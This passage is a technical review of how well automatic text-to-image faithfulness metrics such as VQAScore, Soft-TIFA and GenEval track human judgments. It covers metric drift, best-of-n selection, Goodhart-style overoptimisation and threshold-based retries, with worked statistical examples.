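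All these figures are pooled over prompts of very different lengths, which inflates them. People passed 58% of Gemini's images for three-element prompts and 4% for ten-element prompts. Based on the published pass rates, a metric that ignored the image and scored longer prompts lower would have an AUC of about 75% on Gemini's images.

### Whether separate questions age better

Kamath and colleagues argue that Soft-TIFA should drift less than VQAScore, because an unfamiliar image may affect a backend less when the question is about one simple element. They tested this with three backends from the same family: Qwen2-VL (August 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) and Qwen3-VL (September 2025). For each backend, they computed a separate AUC on each generator's images. VQAScore's AUC was high for generators older than the backend and fell for newer ones, while Soft-TIFA GM's AUC fell less.

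This supports the argument, but the test is small and prompt length distorts it. Stable Diffusion 2.1 got only 2.5% of the prompts right, or about ten of its 400 rated images, all for prompts of three or four elements. Predicting correctness from prompt length alone would therefore give an AUC of about 90% for this generator, compared with 75% for Gemini. Some decline in AUC from old generators to new ones would appear even if the backend handled new images well. The comparison between the two metrics is more convincing because both scored the same images. But none of the eight generators is newer than Qwen3-VL, Soft-TIFA's default backend, so the test doesn't show whether Soft-TIFA becomes less reliable on images from generators newer than its backend. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that Soft-TIFA may also drift over time.

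Swapping the backend provides better evidence. Moving from Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL raised VQAScore's AUC from 87.0% to 92.4%, but raised Soft-TIFA GM's only from 93.0% to 94.5%. Chen and colleagues' comparison on TIFA160 shows the same pattern.

But a stable AUC doesn't guarantee an accurate benchmark score. People passed 31.0% of Gemini's images on GenEval 2, while Soft-TIFA GM scored them 44.6. That 13.6-point gap is the largest for any of the eight generators and not much smaller than the 17.7-point gap that discredited GenEval, though it is in the opposite direction. GM's formula probably contributes to the gap. If the wrong element in a ten-element image gets a probability of 0.05 and the other nine get 0.98 each, GM is still 0.73, but a person would fail the image. Newer generators produce more of these near misses. AM, which estimates something easier, is within two points of the human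 figure for all four of the newest generators.

Soft-TIFA also has trouble with actions. For relations such as "chasing", it gave the newest generators an average of 31.4, against 65.0 from people.

### GPT-5.5 rechecks 227 rejected images

A second audit of GenEval appeared in *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026). The paper presents a system that checks each image against a list of the prompt's requirements, then edits it or starts again until the checks pass. The old GenEval detector passed 90% of the system's images. The pass rates imply that there were 2,212 images, four per prompt, and that GenEval rejected 227. Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check the rejected images, and it accepted 190 of them (83.7%).

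| Task | Rejected by GenEval | Accepted by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding (two coloured objects) | 90 | 75 |
| Colour of one object | 41 | 29 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| Single object | 3 | 3 |

As Mun and colleagues point out, 83.7% is the share of GenEval's rejections that GPT-5.5 judged mistaken, not GenEval's error rate. If GPT-5.5 was right every time, GenEval wrongly rejected 190 of 2,212 images, about 9%. A high share of mistaken rejections is normal when nearly all the images are faithful. Suppose a detector catches every faulty image but wrongly rejects 8% of faithful ones. If 500 of 1,000 images are faithful, 40 of its 540 rejections are mistakes (7%), but if 980 are faithful, 78 of its 98 rejections are mistakes (80%).

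Nobody checked the 1,985 images that GenEval accepted, so the audit could find only wrong rejections, and correcting them could only raise the system's score. The audit also covered only Mun and colleagues' own system. Two rival methods using the same generator passed about 96% of the time under the same detector, and we can't tell from the audit whether GenEval wrongly rejected more of Mun and colleagues' images than of the rivals', or whether the rivals' images were better.

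The auditor in EPIC is also a model, and no human labels confirm its 190 acceptances. Adding a second model might not help much. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a vision-language model from a different family judged images again and made the same kind of mistake as the first. The EPIC audit is consistent with the human audit by Kamath and colleagues, but it is much weaker evidence that GenEval has drifted.

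### When to re-rate, and which images

By the Stable Diffusion 3 models of 2024, GenEval's scores already differed from human judgments by 5 to 7 points, more than the improvements developers were using it to detect. This suggests that a team should collect new ratings when its models change rather than on a fixed schedule: whenever it first uses a metric on a clearly better generator or one with a different style, and again after changing the metric's backend. At the recent pace of releases, that means at least once a year.

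The core of the sample should be random images from the new generator, including ones that the metric accepts. If the metric and the raters disagree on a fifth of the images, 400 images are enough to measure the gap between their scores to within about 4 points. Ghosh and colleagues paid $3,600 for 6,000 annotations, so three ratings for each of 400 images would cost roughly $700 at their rates.

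Extra images are most useful where the metric is most likely to fail. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), compositional and relational cases made up 53% of the disagreements between an automatic judge and the majority of five people. A team that adds more such cases should report them separately or give them less weight, or the overall gap will look too large. If people pass nearly every image, the prompts also need replacing, because too few failures remain to test whether the metric can detect them.

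Each round should also include some images from earlier rounds, in case the raters' judgment has changed. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports such a change in a study where people rated research ideas in two waves. The new ideas in the second wave scored 0.29 points higher, but an unchanged idea from the first wave also scored higher, by 0.44 points. Raters used to better pictures may become stricter about old ones, and without repeated images this would look like drift in the metric.

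## Why correlation on ordinary images can fail to predict results under selection

New human ratings show how well a metric agrees with people on typical images from a current generator. But a user who generates 1,000 images for one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one gets an image from roughly the top 0.1% of scores. Images that extreme have almost no influence on a correlation computed over a few hundred ordinary ones. Whether this matters depends on how scores relate to quality among the highest-scoring images.

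### When correlation does predict the gain

Take all the images that a generator might produce for one prompt. Let m be an image's metric score and q its true quality, meaning its faithfulness as careful raters would judge it. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. Suppose that m and q are jointly normal with correlation r, so that a plot of one against the other forms a smooth oval cloud. Then the average quality of images with score m is

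E[q | m] = r × m

Best-of-n keeps the image with the highest m. Its expected score is eₙ, the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Averaging the equation above over all possible winners gives

expected quality of the chosen image = r × eₙ

Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that is accurate for anything from two draws to 100 million:

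eₙ ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For 1,000 draws it gives 3.24. For nine draws the exact value is 1.485. With r = 0.7, the expected gains are therefore

- n = 9: 0.7 × 1.485 = 1.04 standard deviations
- n = 1,000: 0.7 × 3.24 = 2.27 standard deviations

Here the correlation r is the only property of the metric that affects the gain. Halving r halves the gain for any number of candidates n. More candidates always increase the gain, but with sharply diminishing returns. Going from nine candidates to 1,000 takes 111 times as many images and little more than doubles the gain.

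In this formula, r is the within-prompt correlation, and the standard deviation measures how much quality varies among images of one prompt. A metric with a pooled correlation of 0.7 might have a within-prompt correlation of only 0.3. Its gain at n = 9 would be 0.45 standard deviations, instead of the 1.04 calculated from the pooled correlation.

### Adding one bad image in a thousand

Now suppose that 0.1% of the generator's images are exploits, which score +5 on the metric but have a true quality of −2. The other 99.9% behave exactly as before. The new correlation follows from the averages, the covariance and the variances:

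- average score: 0.001 × 5 = 0.005
- average quality: 0.001 × (−2) = −0.002
- covariance: 0.999 × 0.7 + 0.001 × 5 × (−2) − 0.005 × (−0.002) = 0.689
- variance of the scores: 0.999 + 0.001 × 25 − 0.005² = 1.024
- variance of quality: 0.999 + 0.001 × 4 − 0.002² = 1.003
- correlation: 0.689 / √(1.024 × 1.003) = 0.68

The correlation has fallen from 0.70 to 0.68. This drop would be hard to notice in a test with 800 images, the size of TIFA160, because the standard error of a correlation near 0.7 is about 0.02 even if the images are independent. If one image in 1,000 is an exploit, there is also a 45% chance (0.999⁸⁰⁰) that 800 random images include none.

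Under selection, an exploit almost always wins if there is one among the candidates, because an ordinary image scores above 5 only about three times in ten million. The chance of having no exploit among n candidates is 0.999ⁿ, so

expected quality = 0.999ⁿ × 0.7 × eₙ + (1 − 0.999ⁿ) × (−2)

At n = 9 this is 0.991 × 1.04 − 0.009 × 2 = 1.01, almost the same as without exploits. At n = 1,000 it is 0.368 × 2.27 − 0.632 × 2 = −0.43, which is worse than picking an image at random.

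| Candidates | Chance of an exploit among them | Expected quality without exploits | Expected quality with exploits | Expected metric score with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| 30 | 3% | 1.43 | 1.33 | 2.13 |
| 200 | 18% | 1.92 | 1.21 | 3.15 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.27 | −0.43 | 4.35 |

Expected quality peaks at about 70 candidates and, by about 750, drops below that of a random pick. The metric score rises throughout, so a user who watched only the score would think the extra candidates were helping.

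A general result explains why the damage appears so late. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe each candidate by its quantile u, the share of the generator's outputs that score lower. With Q(u) as the average quality at quantile u, best-of-n has the expected quality

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1

The factor n × uⁿ⁻¹ is the probability density of the winner's quantile. As n grows, it concentrates near u = 1, and with 64 candidates nearly half the winners come from the top 1%. In the example, Q(u) climbs to about 3.5 just below the top 0.1%, where ordinary images score almost 5, and then falls to −2. Gui and colleagues prove that if two metrics have the same curve except in the top share δ, their results under best-of-n differ by at most

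(highest quality − lowest quality) × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ)

With δ = 0.001, the last factor is 0.9% at nine candidates and 63% at 1,000, as in the table. The formula for V(n) depends on the metric's scores only through their order, so squeezing them into a range from 0 to 1 wouldn't help, because the exploits would still rank above everything else.

### Faulty images whose scores vary more

Selection can also fail without a separate group of exploits. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct output and the highest-scoring incorrect one. The paper studies language models, but the same mathematics applies when the outputs are faithful and faulty images.

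Suppose faithful images have normally distributed scores with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while faulty images average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A random faithful image outscores a random faulty one 80% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.80. When the highest-scoring of n candidates is selected, the faithful images' higher average matters most if n is small. The faulty images' wider spread matters more as n increases, and the chance of choosing a faithful image approaches zero as n grows without limit.

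Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point as

n* = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

For this example n* is exp(1/0.32), or about 23. They present it as a rough scale, not the best number of candidates, and it is very rough here. The highest-scoring faithful and faulty images have equal expected scores only when there are about 100 of each, since 1 + 0.6 × 2.5 and 0 + 1 × 2.5 are both 2.5. If half the images are faithful, that means about 200 candidates, and choosing the highest-scoring one is then little better than choosing at random.

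The effect of selection also depends on the shape of the error distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a score that equals true quality plus an error unrelated to it. If large errors are very rare, as in a normal distribution, stronger selection keeps raising quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that huge ones are much more common, the highest scores come from huge errors, and expected quality returns to that of a random pick as selection strengthens. Gui and colleagues add an intermediate case, the Laplace distribution, where quality levels off.

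In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of failure, where pushing the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. Heavy-tailed errors unrelated to quality produce the weak form. The exploits in the table produce the strong form because they are worse than the average image.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

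Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind it.

**Regressional.** Choosing a high score also chooses for luck. Suppose that 20 pictures of a red cube and two blue balls are all about equally faithful, but small differences in lighting change the backend's probability of "Yes". The winner is then mostly the picture with the luckiest lighting. If the score is quality plus independent normal noise, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the share of the apparent gain that is real is

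variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

This equals r², or 0.49 for r = 0.7. An image that scores one rating point above average is therefore only about half a point better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind of error as seemingly the easiest to beat, since one can discount the score. Discounting corrects the forecast but doesn't change which image ranks first when all the scores are equally noisy.

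**Extremal.** Very high scores can come from images unlike those used to measure the correlation. In the example above, about 97% of images scoring above 4 are exploits, even though score and quality rise together over nearly the whole range. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) reports a real case with DNO, a method that repeatedly adjusts an image or its starting noise to raise the score. When DNO was used to increase the PickScore of images from SDXL, fine high-frequency patterns raised the score while the picture visibly collapsed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to regions thinly represented in the scorer's training data.

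A metric can correlate with human judgments because both depend on a shared cause, and then raising the metric's score doesn't improve the judgments. Suppose better generators make pictures that are both sharper and more faithful to the prompt, so a metric that rewards sharpness agrees well with people. A developer could then raise the scores by running every image through a sharpening filter, which wouldn't correct errors such as the wrong number of balls.

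In the adversarial case, someone whose aim differs from that of the metric's users can exploit the metric. If a public leaderboard ranks generators by their VQAScore with a known backend, a company could train its generator on pictures that this backend overrates. This would raise the company's rank and mislead the leaderboard's users.

Best-of-n with a fixed generator is mainly subject to the regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart effect. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal kind requires someone to intervene in how the images are made, and the adversarial kind requires another party. When the noise is normal and independent, regressional effects alone can't make quality fall, because expected quality keeps rising with the score. If quality falls as n grows, some other effect is present among the highest-scoring images.

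### Selection pressure and overoptimisation curves

Comparing different amounts of selection requires a measure of how hard a procedure selects. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P, Q) = average over P of log(P / Q)

Here P is the distribution of chosen outputs and Q that of the generator's ordinary outputs. For best-of-n, the ratio P/Q at quantile u is n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log u among the winners is −1/n, so

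KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, this is 1.31 at n = 9, 5.91 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. Selection pressure therefore grows slowly with n, and going from 1,000 to 60,000 candidates adds less than going from nine to 1,000.

Gao and colleagues used this measure in 2022 to study the equivalent problem in language models. Their metrics were reward models, which predict how much people would like a text answer. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and selected answers with the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

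The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain in gold score. α describes the early gain and β describes the later loss, and both depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000 and tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the models did little better than chance.

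The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the gold score peaked at 2 nats, or about 19 candidates, it would fall back to its starting value at 8 nats, or about 8,100 candidates.

In the jointly normal case, β is almost zero. The ratio eₙ/d is 1.30 at n = 9 and 1.33 at n = 1,000, so the gain is nearly linear in d, with a slope of about 1.3 × r. Gao and colleagues similarly interpret α as reflecting regressional effects, and they attribute β mostly to extremal effects. A correlation measured on ordinary images provides information about the curve's initial slope but little about where the curve turns down.

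Later work has corrected and extended these results:

- **The formula is an upper bound.** Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that log n − (n − 1)/n can exceed the true divergence. It is nearly exact when the generator is unlikely to produce the same output twice. If there are only two equally likely outputs, the true value never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. Ties have the same effect on images: if a question-based metric gives half the candidates full marks and the rest equal lower marks, extra candidates soon add no pressure.
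- **The reinforcement-learning curve has a wider reach.** *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard.
- **More training data raises the peak slowly.** Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons. This factor rises by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. They liken the whole process to choosing among normal draws with noisy feedback.

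Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or damage. The curves come from language models and a simulated judge, so their values of α and β can't be carried over to VQAScore or any other image metric.

### What the argument proves

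The example with exploits shows that correlation alone doesn't guarantee good results under strong selection. Two metrics can have correlations of 0.70 and 0.68, too close for a typical test to distinguish, while one picks excellent images from 1,000 candidates and the other picks bad ones. Pairwise accuracy has the same weakness. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the scorer had a ranking accuracy of 0.83, but quality still fell as the number of candidates grew.

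The example does not prove that any particular metric has such exploits, since the 0.1%, +5 and −2 are invented. Results on real reward models for text are fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues sampled thousands of texts and found that the scores of the two models they examined looked light-tailed, though they doubt that the errors are independent of quality. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on public sets of answers to maths, science, coding and other tasks, and found few failures, all in code generation. In a separate experiment with 256 answers per maths problem, no model clearly got worse with more candidates when given both the question and the answer. When given only the answer, one model's accuracy peaked at four candidates and was six percentage points lower at 256.

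Like the 800-image test, these larger tests can miss rare exploits. The public sets had 32 answers per prompt, and in the example above 32 candidates would include an exploit only 3% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove that testing selection on any finite number of candidates cannot establish that it stays safe with more. Success with a few images is therefore weak evidence of success with many. *GenAI-Bench* reports that choosing among three to nine candidates by VQAScore raised human ratings, but at n = 9 exploits would barely change the expected gain, which in the example is 1.04 without them and 1.01 with them.

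*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can return only outputs the generator already produces, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the generator produces that exploit and how many outputs are drawn. Training the generator on the metric removes this limit, because it can make rare exploits common.

Rating selected images finds exploits far more efficiently than enlarging an ordinary test. If people rated 50 random images from the example, they would have a 5% chance of seeing an exploit. If they rated the top-scoring image out of 1,000 for each of 50 prompts, about 32 of the 50 would be exploits. Both tests need 50 human ratings, but the second also requires scoring 50,000 images with the metric first.

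## Letting a metric choose among candidate images

To find out whether a metric picks good images, researchers use it for best-of-n selection and have people rate the winners. They then need two comparisons. A random pick shows what the user would have got without the metric, and the image that people rate highest shows the most that any choice could achieve. Together they give the share of the attainable gain:

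share = (metric's picks − random picks) / (best images − random picks)

where each term is an average human rating. A random choice scores 0%, a perfect one 100%, and a metric that prefers worse images scores below zero.

### GenAI-Rank

For this test, *GenAI-Bench* used a dataset called GenAI-Rank, which contains 800 of its prompts, drawn at random. DALL-E 3 and SDXL each generated nine images per prompt. Three people rated each image from 1 to 5, for a total of 43,200 ratings. Since every candidate image already has ratings, anyone can test a new metric on the dataset without hiring more raters.

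The table shows how much using each metric to choose among nine images raised the average rating, with the share of the attainable gain in brackets. "Advanced" prompts are the harder ones, such as those that involve counting or negation. VQ2 is an older question-based metric.

| Chosen by | DALL-E 3, all prompts | DALL-E 3, advanced | SDXL, all prompts | SDXL, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | +0.58 | +0.69 | +0.65 | +0.68 |
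| VQAScore | +0.22 (38%) | +0.28 (41%) | +0.26 (40%) | +0.27 (40%) |
| DSG | +0.09 (16%) | +0.07 (10%) | +0.09 (14%) | +0.09 (13%) |
| PickScore | +0.06 (10%) | +0.04 (6%) | +0.17 (26%) | +0.15 (22%) |
| ImageReward | +0.05 (9%) | +0.06 (9%) | +0.14 (22%) | +0.13 (19%) |
| HPS v2 | +0.04 (7%) | +0.01 (1%) | +0.15 (23%) | +0.13 (19%) |
| VQ2 | +0.03 (5%) | +0.02 (3%) | +0.07 (11%) | +0.06 (9%) |
| CLIPScore | −0.02 (−3%) | −0.04 (−6%) | +0.07 (11%) | +0.04 (6%) |

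Selecting images with VQAScore gives the largest gain in every column, though that gain is about 60% smaller than the gain from perfect selection. VQAScore's developers describe it as two to three times as effective as the other metrics, but the ratio varies more than that. Its gain is only 1.5 times PickScore's for SDXL, but four times that of DSG, the runner-up, for DALL-E 3 on advanced prompts.

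Choosing the best of several images doesn't make up for a weaker generator. When the image with the highest human rating is chosen from each set of nine SDXL images, the chosen images average 3.95, while randomly chosen DALL-E 3 images average 4.03.

The shares probably understate the metrics' performance somewhat. The perfect chooser picks images using the same ratings that measure its gain, so the gain is inflated when it picks images that had generous raters. Suppose 60% of the variance in ratings among images of one prompt reflects real differences between the images and the rest is rater error. The largest real gain for DALL-E 3 would then be about 0.58 × √0.6 = 0.45, and VQAScore's share would rise from 38% to 49%.

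If scores and ratings are jointly normal within each prompt, choosing by the metric gains r × eₙ standard deviations and choosing perfectly gains eₙ, so the share equals the within-prompt correlation r. By this rough estimate, VQAScore's within-prompt correlation with the ratings is about 0.4, compared with a pooled correlation of 0.50 on *GenAI-Bench*. PickScore and ImageReward drop much further on DALL-E 3, from a pooled correlation of 0.35 to about 0.1 within prompts.

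### From three candidates to nine

Having more candidates to choose from doesn't help every metric. On advanced prompts for DALL-E 3, CLIPScore's picks were 0.02 points better than random with three candidates and 0.04 points worse with nine. PickScore's gain over random fell from 0.05 to 0.04 and HPS v2's from 0.03 to 0.01, while VQAScore's rose from 0.15 to 0.28. If scores and ratings were jointly normal, the gain should grow by a factor of about 1.8 between three and nine candidates, which is close to the factor of 1.9 for VQAScore.

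*GenAI-Bench* gives no confidence intervals for these gains, but we can make a rough estimate of their standard error. The perfect chooser's gains suggest that ratings of one prompt's images have a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 points. If it is 0.5, the standard error of an average gain over 800 prompts is 0.5/√800, or about 0.018. VQAScore's gain of 0.22 is therefore far too large to be due to chance, but CLIPScore's −0.02 could easily be. The four metrics with gains between 0.04 and 0.09 on DALL-E 3 are too close together to rank with any confidence.

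The averages for basic, advanced and all prompts imply that about 520 of the 800 prompts were advanced. For those prompts, the standard error of a change between three and nine candidates is about 0.025, so CLIPScore's fall of 0.06 is 2.4 standard errors. That would be significant if it were the only change tested, but the results contain 28 such changes (seven metrics, two generators, basic and advanced prompts), and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that luck alone would make at least one of them this large. On SDXL, no metric did worse with nine candidates than with three in either group of prompts. The fall is a reason to test CLIPScore with more candidates, but only weak evidence that it tends to score worse images higher.

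### Whether GenAI-Bench predicts the order

A developer who had only the agreement figures from *GenAI-Bench* would have chosen the right metric, since VQAScore leads there too. Those figures predict the order of the other metrics less well. Across the seven metrics, the Spearman correlation between pairwise accuracy on *GenAI-Bench* and gain on GenAI-Rank is 0.79 for DALL-E 3 and 0.63 for SDXL. Without VQAScore, it falls to 0.66 and 0.41. With only seven metrics, a correlation of 0.63 would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

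HPS v2 has the most surprising result. It ranks last of the seven metrics on *GenAI-Bench* but third at choosing among SDXL images, where its gain is twice CLIPScore's. Pooling probably hid this ability, as it can with any preference-trained scorer. DSG, by contrast, drops from second on DALL-E 3 to fifth on SDXL. The preference-trained scorers may have had an advantage on SDXL if many of its images differed in visible defects as well as in faithfulness.

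The test favours pooled agreement in one respect, because the same designers wrote the prompts for both datasets and the ratings use the same scale. Even so, DALL-E 3 averaged 3.4 on advanced prompts in the main study and 3.77 in GenAI-Rank, a larger difference than the whole gain from choosing images with VQAScore. A rating of selected images therefore means little unless the same people also rated unselected ones.

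### Sixteen candidates, checked by hand

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* reports a second human evaluation, with a newer generator and more candidates. Its 398 prompts follow GenEval's templates, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generated the images. The main model used to choose among them was InternVL3.5-8B, which scored each image with VQAScore's yes/no question.

The first test compared several methods of picking one image from the candidates for each prompt, and counted an image as correct only if two automatic judges both passed it. A random pick was correct for 41.2% of the prompts, and a perfect method would have reached 75.6% with 16 candidates. PickScore reached 46.5% (15% of the possible gain over a random pick), CLIPScore 47.2% (17%) and InternVL 58.8% (51%). Doubling the candidates to 32 raised InternVL's result only to 60.3%.

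People then judged one of InternVL's picks for each prompt and accepted 70.4% of them. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the two automatic judges, accepted 77.1% of the same images, overrating them by almost seven points. For unselected images from a version of the generator trained with reinforcement learning, people accepted 75.9% and Qwen3-VL accepted 76.6%, a difference of less than one point.

The difference comes from the faulty images. Qwen3-VL passed 95% of the correct images in both groups, but 34.7% of the faulty picks and 18.8% of the faulty unselected images. InternVL had scored each faulty pick above 15 alternatives, so the faults that remained tended to be ones that vision-language models miss. Two other judges, one from another model family and one four times as large, passed faulty picks in the same way.

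This is the most direct evidence that accuracy on ordinary images can overstate accuracy on selected ones. With about 118 faulty selected images and 96 faulty unselected ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the unselected images came from a retrained generator whose mistakes may be easier to spot. Random images from the original generator would have isolated the effect of selection better.

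Even a better metric can't pick a correct image if none of the candidates is correct. For prompts that specify a position, such as one object to the left of another, a person looking through eight images found a correct one only 52% of the time.

### Searches over 64 to 390 candidates

Studies of larger searches report bigger improvements, but they measure them with other metrics, not human ratings. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated 96 candidates for each of 200 prompts with FLUX.1-dev. They selected images using CLIPScore, ImageReward, an aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt, or the average of the three ranks. They then scored the selected images with the other metrics and with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which graded each image out of 100.

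| Chosen by | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No choice (one image) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Choosing images by aesthetic score lowered their CLIPScore, and vice versa. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking, by analogy with reward hacking (a "verifier" is the metric used to choose). The losses were only about 2%, and Gemini's grade rose whichever metric was used. The researchers argue that search shifts the results towards images the metric scores highly without ruining them, because it leaves the generator unchanged. Gemini's grade is a weak check on faithfulness, however, because accuracy to the prompt is only one of the five qualities it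 averages.

In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) tested up to 390 candidates from a different generator, Infinity, which builds an image in 13 steps from coarse to fine. When they selected images by ImageReward, going from 54 random candidates to 390 raised the selected images' ImageReward from 1.41 to 1.52, but their CLIPScore stayed at 0.72. When they selected by CLIPScore, CLIPScore rose from 0.78 to 0.80 while the aesthetic score fell from 5.91 to 5.83. Adding candidates kept raising the score used for selection, while the other scores mostly changed little.

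Riise and colleagues also compared different metrics for choosing the image, using the same generator and 195 candidates each time. They took the prompts from *T2I-CompBench++* and scored the chosen images with that benchmark's own automatic metrics. The first row gives the scores without any choice, and the rows below it give the change from those scores. The metric in the last row is a version of the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

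| Chosen by | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Counting | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No choice (score) | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic predictor | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CLIPScore | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.09 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| ImageReward | +0.09 | +0.15 | +0.13 | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Average rank | +0.06 | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
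| LLaVA-OneVision | +0.07 | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.02 |

The best metric for choosing an image depends on the skill being tested. ImageReward leads slightly on colour, shape and texture, but using it to choose among 195 candidates barely improved the score for spatial relations, while using LLaVA-OneVision raised that score by 0.10. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that ImageReward is no better than chance when two images differ only in arrangement. LLaVA-OneVision takes 500 milliseconds to check each image, 20 times as long as ImageReward, which takes 25.

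ImageReward's lead on attributes may come partly from how the benchmark scores them. The benchmark uses a BLIP model to score colour, shape and texture, and ImageReward is also built from a BLIP model. The two may share some mistakes, so ImageReward could choose images that the benchmark also overrates. People would have to rate the chosen images to settle this.

The spatial result doesn't hold for every generator either. On the same benchmark, Ma and colleagues found that using ImageReward to choose among 64 candidates from FLUX.1-dev raised the spatial score from 0.24 to 0.32. This may be because many of FLUX's failures were missing objects, which ImageReward can detect and the benchmark's spatial rule counts as errors.

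Commercial image services often return at most four images per prompt, according to Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026) in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*. The GenAI-Rank results for three candidates, where selecting by VQAScore added 0.13 points for both generators, are therefore closer to everyday use than the results of a search over 195.

### Stopping at the first image that passes

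Some systems generate images one at a time and return the first that scores above a threshold. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, show that the metric's error rates then cap the result, however many attempts the system makes. For one prompt,

odds that the returned image is correct = odds for a random image × (share of correct images accepted / share of faulty images accepted)

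Suppose 40% of a generator's images are correct, and the metric accepts 90% of correct images and 30% of faulty ones. The odds that an accepted image is correct are then (0.4/0.6) × (0.9/0.3) = 2, so two-thirds of accepted images are correct. Generating more images makes it more likely that at least one is accepted, but it doesn't raise that proportion.

In their experiments, up to four attempts raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.80. On GenEval 2's longer prompts, the same metric accepted few images. Five attempts with another generator added only 4.2 points there, while choosing with the benchmark's own metric would have added 18.3. The metric's developers had trained it for GenEval, and automatic evaluators scored both results, so the gain on GenEval may be larger partly because the metric and the benchmark check the same things.

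A threshold chosen by checking single images can let through more errors when the system gets several attempts per prompt. A team might set the threshold so that at most 30% of the single images that pass are wrong, then allow 16 attempts per prompt. If 80% of images pass for an easy prompt and 5% for a hard one, a single attempt is 16 times as likely to pass for the easy prompt. With 16 attempts, the system returns an image for the easy prompt almost every time and for the hard prompt 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). Hard prompts therefore account for a much larger share of the output, and their accepted images are more likely to be wrong.

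*Calibrate What You SHIP* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on GenEval 2 with up to 16 candidates from FLUX.1-dev. A separate vision-language model scored each image's loss from 0 to 1, and the target was an average of at most 0.30. A threshold set on single images gave an average loss of 0.310 among the released images. Setting the threshold by running the whole procedure on held-out prompts lowered it to 0.162. The first threshold missed the target by only 0.010, so much of that drop probably comes from the method's safety margin, which grows when there are fewer released images to check.

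### Showcase images

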